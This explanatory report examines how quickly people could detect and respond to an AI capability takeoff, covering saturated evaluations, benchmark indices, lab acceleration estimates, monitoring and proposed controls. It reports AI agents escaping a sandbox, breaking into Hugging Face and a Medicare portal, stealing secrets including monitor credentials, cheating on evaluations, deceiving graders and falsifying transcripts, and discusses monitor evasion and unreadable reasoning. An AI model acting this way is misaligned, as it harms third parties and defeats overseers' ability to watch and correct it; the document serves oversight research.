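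A small design change can trigger a new evaluation under any of these rules, but mostly after somebody has noticed that the system is more capable. OpenAI's wording fits this case best, though a small update can count as unexpectedly capable only after someone has measured it. If nobody measures it, the change won't be examined until the next scheduled test or report, which at Anthropic could be up to six months away.

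A developer may also decide that an old assessment still applies. Anthropic did this openly in 2025 when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage its work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its conclusion also held for future models within a specified scope. This saves a lot of work when models improve gradually. After an unrecognised jump, though, the new model would seem to fall within that scope, and the developer would apply to it a conclusion about a weaker model.

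The scheduled reports can have weaknesses too. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said about automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized a staff survey on model use for its small sample and coarse questions, and thought the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and Anthropic's own monitoring for acceleration. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the measurements that would have shown a jump.

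### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. A much better model then scores almost the same as a slightly better one. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, ran into this problem in 2026. METR gives a model software, machine-learning and security tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

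In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the rest were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tracker therefore could not have reliably shown a jump in a model's true horizon from 20 hours to 200.

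Readings within the suite's range are imprecise as well. The January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 170 to 729. At METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024, that interval spans about six months of progress, so a single reading could miss a jump worth a few months. The estimates also depend more on the analysis as the hard tasks run out. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed earlier models' horizons less.

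Equal multiples on the chart also do not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 are about equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from about 2 minutes to 30 and look like a jump.

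METR published an updated suite of tasks on 20 November 2026. The post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

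The update lets the suite measure more capable AI and covers judgement, which a self-improving AI would need to decide what is worth trying. But it came about nine months after METR called the previous suite nearly saturated. The longest tasks are also the slowest to build and time, so test designers will tend to fall behind whenever progress speeds up.

### Tests that bring out too little

Weak elicitation causes the opposite problem, where the test could measure higher scores but the model doesn't show what it can do. The clearest example is the gap of 36 to 80 points between GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. METR found smaller effects when it switched its testing software in January. Of five models tested on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, and o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new.

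Evaluators try to correct for this by adjusting the tools and prompts on a small practice set before the real test, which takes time. METR then runs the model six times on each task, which should take about a day. In practice, software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. That is a modest delay in a takeoff lasting months, but the result would come too late in one lasting three days.

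Cheating can distort a model's test score. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly gained access to hidden information that helped it complete difficult evaluations. Evaluators who miss this will overrate the model at the intended task, but if they throw out every such run, they may underrate its ability to get around restrictions.

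A standard test can also miss a change in how a model works. Evaluators normally let a model write out its chain of thought, which people can read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates how long a task Astra can do without writing anything out, and finds a significant rise above the earlier trend. The estimate is uncertain because the test set has too few long tasks. If it is right, Astra can do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it, and ordinary test scores would not have shown this.

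Outside evaluators have less time than developers do. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. The evaluation, which METR called preliminary, examined whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research and whether the new model would. Such tests can show that a model is much better at those five kinds of work, but a jump in anything else could go unnoticed.

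### How soon would a public index show an acceleration?

No single test lasts long enough to give a good trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with new data. It gives each model m a capability C, and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, then chooses the values that best fit the known scores:

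score of model m on test b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as a model gets better. We can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests.

The formula also shows that faster progress is hard to see on a test that is nearly saturated. Between 2023 and 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Suppose a test has a slope of 4 and today's best model scores 90 per cent on it. After a year, the best score would be 98.8 per cent at the normal pace and 99.9 per cent at double the pace. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. On a harder test with the same slope, where today's best model scores 10 per cent, the best score after a year would be 50 per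 cent at the normal pace and 90 per cent at double the pace.

To find out how soon the index would reveal an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated one. They generated artificial models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. In one version they spread 600 models over ten years, created 30 tests that got harder at a constant rate, and gave each model a random quarter of the tests. They added random noise and discarded scores near 0 or 100 per cent. A program given only the scores then fitted two straight lines to the best models and estimated the date where the lines met. They counted a detection if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

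With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. It did not detect an eightfold acceleration much sooner, but noise had a much larger effect. Raising noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A takeoff from a small design change would probably start with one company's models, so the case where only a quarter accelerate is more relevant.

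Because a faster acceleration takes nearly as long to detect, more progress happens in the meantime:

progress before detection = detection lag × speed-up

| Speed of progress | With a 3-month lag | With an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 6 months of normal progress | 16 months |
| 4 times normal | 1 year | 2 years 8 months |
| 8 times normal | 2 years | 5 years 4 months |

The eight-month column illustrates how noisy data could lengthen the lag, assuming it grew about fourfold from two months at the lowest noise level. Scores are also available immediately in the simulation, whereas real companies release models some time after finishing them, and evaluators need time to test them.

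False alarms are the other problem. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress with no acceleration, the program reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period covered. If a real acceleration were under way in 10 of 100 periods and the program caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so only about 23 per cent of its alarms would be real. Few companies would stop a training run on that evidence. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, and they think better statistical techniques could reduce the errors.

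The method tests for a change in slope, but a small design change might produce one step up and then progress at the old rate. If the step were worth a year of progress, models would have advanced by a year and a half six months later, which would look like three times the normal speed. After a year it would look like double speed, and after two years like 1.5 times. The program might report an acceleration at first and withdraw it later, but it would never identify a single step. With just one new model on the chart, an analyst couldn't tell a step from a faster trend, or rule out an unusually good result.

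When applied to real scores, the method found a break in April 2024. Progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the twofold threshold. The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to four at about the same time, so the break is probably real. Reasoning models explain some of the acceleration, but the first one reached the public in September 2024, several months after the estimated break. Ho and colleagues published their analysis more than a year and a half after the estimated break. They didn't have the method in 2024, so we can't infer much from this delay about how fast it would work now, but the data for a live test existed while the change was happening.

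Companies might also inflate a public trend by training for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared tests whose results leading companies had advertised with other tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised tests, or between two and three months of progress, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Claude Mythos Preview: above one trend and near another

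In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found Claude Mythos Preview well above the earlier trend on hacking tasks, but the model was close to trend on Epoch's general index.

Both can be right, because a general index dilutes a gain in one field. Cybench was the only one of the 38 tests in the 2025 study devoted to hacking. Ho and colleagues found that a doubling of the time horizon goes with a rise in capability of about 0.19 units, or four months of progress. A model that could handle hacking tasks four times as long as expected would therefore be about eight months ahead in that field. If it was on trend in everything else, averaging across all 38 tests would put it only about a week ahead overall. This estimate is rough because the index isn't a plain average, but no analyst would notice a lead that small.

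Breaking into a network takes a long series of steps, so a modest gain in reliability can make a model much better at it while barely raising its score on a test of short, separate questions. Mythos was also reportedly larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so some of its lead may have been a one-off gain from size.

Someone who watched only the general index would have missed the change that mattered most to people defending computer networks, while tracking only hacking might have led them to conclude that AI as a whole had leapt ahead. A takeoff would raise most abilities at once, so the general index is better for detecting one, provided new models are added to it in time. To detect a jump in a single dangerous ability, overseers need a separate trend line for that ability.

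### The speed-up that outsiders couldn't see

A public index can include only models that have been released. Anthropic's progress in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. From August to October, a METR team worked inside the company with access to data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

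The estimate depends on which models go into it.

| Models included | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| All developers' | 1.4 times |

The 1.7 comes from the technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it added newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure for all developers and reports that other reasonable analyses produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the lower figure may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

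In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the unreleased models settle the matter. With public models alone, he writes, one could argue that progress stepped up once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. This is the same difficulty in telling a step from a slope, and the data that would resolve it were inside Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. METR's report came out on 5 November, so outsiders learned of these models' effect on the trend up to four months after training ended.

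The delay was longer for the acceleration itself. If it began around October 2025, independent confirmation took about 13 months, compared with two to three in the simulation. In that time Anthropic, moving at nearly double speed, made roughly as much progress as it would previously have made in two years. Some outsiders suspected the acceleration sooner. Todd (2026) raised the possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, partly because the revenue of AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd points out that total revenue could grow faster even if no company's growth sped up. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

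Insiders had the data earlier but were unsure how to interpret them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, with the true figure more likely to be lower than higher but still plausibly above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a warning is tied to a round number, an organisation can stay just below it for months without triggering the warning.

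Benchmarks may exaggerate all of this. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real research inside companies than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents, for instance, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is double the 23 per cent they completed seven months earlier, in March, but still far short of the many-hour horizons on METR's chart. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, given in the same article, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 a year since late 2024. That difference is much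 smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic.

METR names similar weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. Outsiders can't judge the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

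Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks the company would publish its assessment of where it stood under that policy.

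## Could people respond in time, and what would give them longer?

People would probably have time to respond to a takeoff that lasted months, but not to one that lasted days. In 2026, OpenAI took nine days in one case and up to eight weeks in another to find out that its own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Researchers have proposed ways to gain time, mostly by spotting a jump sooner or slowing developers down, but nearly all of these methods require someone to be watching the right laboratory.

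### Two break-ins that OpenAI discovered late

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a part of its network that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for ways to pass their tests. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and announced the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents.

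OpenAI's technical report gives its side of this timeline and describes several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared piece of software. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but early the next day agents were on the internet again by another route. The leaders handling incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

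The alarm that finally led to action came at 12.03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, not the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In the five and a half hours between the alarm and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A system trying to stay hidden could have attempted to use those sensor credentials.

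The other break-in took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

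| Event | Who found out | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | 2 days |
| | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 8 weeks |
| | Services Australia, on 11 September | 12 weeks |
| | The Prime Minister's office, nine days after the email | 13 weeks |

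Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

These are delays in noticing what agents did, so they are only indirect evidence of how soon anyone would notice a jump in ability. Companies have alarms for intruders, but few have one for a model that has become much better at its work. The Hugging Face case comes closer to a jump than the Medicare one. OpenAI had given its agents shared access to a software store to install what they needed, and the agents used it to work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they reached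 milestones they could not have reached alone. The people running the tests didn't realise that a feature added for convenience had made the group more capable than its members.

An overseer who tracked only model size would also have had no reason to single out the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### More records than people can read

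About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. If they had split the board between them and read it for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, and no time for the roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, each extremely long.

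The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", and used about $400,000 worth of computing credit. The AI classifier was so bad at distinguishing two types of cheating that the investigators merged the categories. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its own monitors read.

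OpenAI's wider search through its records is far larger. In October, the company said it was using about 7,000 chips, at more than $500,000 a day, to have AI models review around 50 petabytes of data. If all of that were plain text, a person reading 3,000 characters a minute without a break would need about 30 million years to read it.

People were also slow compared with the agents. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first post and sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems before dawn. By the afternoon, most of the agents active on the board had joined in, so a daily review meeting would have come too late.

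OpenAI has since set much shorter time limits. AI monitors now read the models' chains of thought and actions, and the company wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the new monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

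An hour would be fast enough for a takeoff lasting a day or two, but nobody has shown that OpenAI can reliably meet that target. Known attacks are easier to catch than unfamiliar ones. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A quick alarm also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June people let the tests continue despite an alarm. Knight Capital's staff likewise did not act on warnings they had before the market opened.

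The bigger gap is that the monitors look for misconduct. OpenAI lists deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behavior. The monitors would not flag a model that suddenly became much better at research and did its work honestly.

### When a better model is also harder to read

Monitoring of this kind works because today's models do much of their reasoning in words. Agents in the Hugging Face case were very open about trying to deceive the graders, and OpenAI later used their written reasoning to work out how the behaviour had developed. It found that agents had increasingly probed forbidden parts of their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model. Evidence of this was already in the records, but nobody had looked for it.

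A single design change could remove this source of evidence and make the model more capable. At each step, a language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses it to choose one token. It adds the token to the text and reads it back at the next step, so a long train of thought has to pass largely through words. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could carry up to 80,000 bits. The useful amount would be much smaller, but a model that read the vector back could still keep more of its work from one step to the next. People could see the numbers but would not know what they meant.

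*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes such a change. Its models reason in "neuralese", an internal language of vectors. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, quotes passages in its study of oversight in which a model called Agent-3 supervises the training of its successor, Agent-4, but can't understand Agent-4's neuralese any better than people can understand Agent-3's. In one version of the story, the developers later return to a readable design, and AI then speeds up their research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. These numbers are fictional, but a real company might face the same choice between speed and readability.

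This change would affect both sides of the timing condition, because higher capability leaves less time before the system becomes dangerous and unreadable reasoning lengthens the detection lag. The engineers would know they had changed the design but might not know what the model could now plan. Reasoning can also become harder to follow even if the model doesn't switch to vectors, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

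### Can monitoring keep up?

EleutherAI's study is a mathematical model of a race between AI that helps people oversee its successors and AI that undermines them. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into "cooperative" and "uncooperative" work. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems. Developers and cooperative AI build monitors and fix the faults they find, while uncooperative AI finds ways round the monitors. The share of bad behaviour that the monitors cover is

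share covered = m ÷ (m + e)

where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring and fixes, and e is the accumulated stock of ways to escape them. Part of e grows by itself, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch even if nothing is trying to hide.

In EleutherAI's model with its central settings, uncooperative work starts at 5 per cent of the total and eventually settles at about 25 per cent, with monitors seeing half of it. The researchers treat anything above 10 per cent as high risk. Either tripling the monitoring or fixing known faults about six times as fast would keep uncooperative work below that level. These results depend on weak evidence. For example, the model assumes that all misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. If only a tenth of it does, uncooperative work levels off at about 1.5 per cent.

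In the central case, the share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. In a takeoff ten times as fast, the share would follow the same path, but those 1.4 years would shrink to about seven weeks. This assumes that monitoring and repairs also speed up tenfold. If a person still has to read an alert and decide what to do, that step would take as long as before, and the real outcome would be worse than the model predicts.

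The model gives a more encouraging result for a sudden takeoff, which could be easier to notice than a slow loss of control, at least for a while. Suppose monitors catch only one case in ten, and the uncooperative share jumps from 5 to 50 per cent. Observed misbehaviour would rise from 0.5 to 5 per cent before the new systems had time to develop better ways of hiding. A gradual rise to the same level might leave no such sign, because evasion could improve along the way. After a sudden jump, the sign would last only until the systems learned to hide better, which might take very capable ones little time.

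Seeing little misbehaviour is weaker evidence about the outcome than seeing a lot. In the simulations, 35 per cent of all runs end well. Among runs where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI and human contributions become equal, 60 per cent end well and 40 per cent still end badly.

### Forecast the result before the run

Before a large training run, a developer can write down the loss and test scores it expects and agree to stop if the results differ too much from those predictions. Under this rule, a surprisingly good result is a reason to stop, whereas engineers would otherwise probably celebrate it.

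The margin has to be tight, because a small difference in loss can represent a lot of progress. In the earlier idealised case, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^-0.05, where C is compute. If efficiency improves 2.83-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a year of progress would lower that part by only about 5%.

| Error below forecast by | Equivalent increase in compute | Equivalent progress |
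|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 2 months |
| 5% | 2.8 times | 1 year |
| 10% | 8.2 times | 2 years |

A developer that stopped training only when the error fell 10 per cent below the forecast would let through a jump worth almost two years of progress. With a good forecast and daily checkpoints, it could detect the jump in about a day. An automatic stop would cut the delay between detection and response to almost zero. Once training has stopped, the network can't improve further unless someone uses it.

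The method fails without a reliable forecast. Loss is a poor guide to a narrow new ability, and changes to post-training or tools need separate predictions for each test. An untried kind of system has no earlier curve to extend. False alarms are also a problem, because after stopping a few runs over software bugs or poor forecasts, managers would be tempted to widen the margin.

### Scale up in stages

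Staged scaling gives people more time by pausing the scale-up while they examine the system. If the company in the story of Sable had gone from 2,000 to 200,000 chips in tenfold steps, two evaluations as long as METR's would have added two to four weeks. Doubling the number of chips each time would have required seven evaluations, adding about seven to fourteen weeks.

Smaller steps are safer because less can change unexpectedly in each one. But without an equation like the one Fermi's team had, a developer can't tell how close the next threshold is, and a system could look ordinary at 20,000 chips and become dangerous at 30,000. It could also behave well during the evaluations because it had worked out what they were for. And stages based on the number of chips don't protect against a change that makes the system much better on the chips it already has.

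### Auditors in the building, reports to government

In September 2026, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic proposed a broader set of measures. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and his colleagues want governments to place auditors inside leading companies. Companies would also have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI for high-stakes research decisions.

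An embedded auditor can see a model months before its release. This access would have removed a delay of up to four months for the unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied. It wouldn't remove the developer's own delay in noticing a problem. An auditor at OpenAI on 12 July would have had access to the same alarms as the staff, and might have missed the attack as they did.

Auditors also depend on what the company lets them do. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have much broader access after serious incidents, including running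 the models and analysing the training data. Even with that access, an auditor who found a dangerous jump in capability could only warn people unless the law or a contract gave someone the power to stop the work.

Written reports are slower. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) describes one of the paper's scenarios, in which AI makes a year's progress in a matter of weeks. If that took four weeks, a regulator that received quarterly reports could be more than three years of progress behind. With weekly reports, it would be up to three months of progress behind, plus any progress made while officials read them. Reports would be more useful earlier, while automation was still building up over months.

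The report also has to reach someone who can act. OpenAI's email about Medicare sat in an inbox for a day and a half, and senior officials learned of it a week later. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company supports mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering for AI-related security incidents. Such a rule would cover break-ins, but unless its wording went further, it would not require a company to report that it had built a far more capable model.

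### Limit the pace

Chan and colleagues also suggest "a speed limit on capabilities growth", which could give people more time than any other measure here. Suppose the limit were twice the earlier rate of progress. A design change that produced two years' progress overnight would use up a year's allowance, so the developer would have to wait a year before making the system any more capable.

A limit can't prevent a jump that nobody expects. The new system would already exist, and people could still misuse it or lose control of it during that year, so the rule would have to restrict its use as well as further training. Enforcement would also require a good measure of progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was so uncertain that an inspector couldn't have used it to tell whether the company had kept to a twofold limit.

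Companies and countries also have a reason to cheat or refuse if they think rivals will. The GovAI paper therefore recommends that governments develop ways to verify an international agreement before they need one. It also proposes running the most dangerous experiments on isolated networks, with a way to shut them down ready. These preparations would help even without a speed limit, because they reduce the response lag.

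According to Olson, the paper treats an intelligence explosion as far from certain, since scarce compute, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. It argues for acting early because "the window for action may close" once one begins.

### Would a developer stop?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading developer can stop expensive work once it knows something is wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted the tests, then all training and use of the research model involved. In late August it was still holding back some work on its models and had delayed the release of Astra. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During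 the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed previously unknown flaws they found.

OpenAI took several days to shut down its model. It learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, but on 29 July someone found one more version still running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the whole company. If a takeoff lasted only a few days, a forgotten copy could matter a great deal.

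All of these pauses followed a visible security failure, whereas a jump in capability might first appear as an unexpectedly high score. A company under pressure from rivals would find it much harder to pause because a model had done well, particularly if the only evidence was that the score differed from its own forecast. It would also have to decide when it was safe to start again. When OpenAI announced in October that it had fixed the flaws METR and Redwood had found in its production safeguards, neither organisation had verified the fixes.

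### Research too small to watch

Byrnes objects that oversight of large data centres would miss the low-compute research he expects to lead to superintelligence. Thousands of organisations have enough chips for the training run he has in mind, too many for governments to put an auditor in each. Reports on how far AI has automated research at OpenAI or Anthropic would not cover a small group with a new learning algorithm.

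The group itself could still forecast its results and scale up in stages, and would lose little by doing so because its runs would be cheap. But it would first have to believe that its system might become dangerous, and if Byrnes is right, it would have little reason to believe this until very late.

Measures that don't depend on finding the source would help more in that case. Chan and colleagues call for emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological attacks and the loss of control over AI. These plans would be useful whether the system came from a large company or a rented office. Hugging Face contained the agents that broke into its systems without knowing whose they were, but this took about two days, even though the agents were trying to pass a test.
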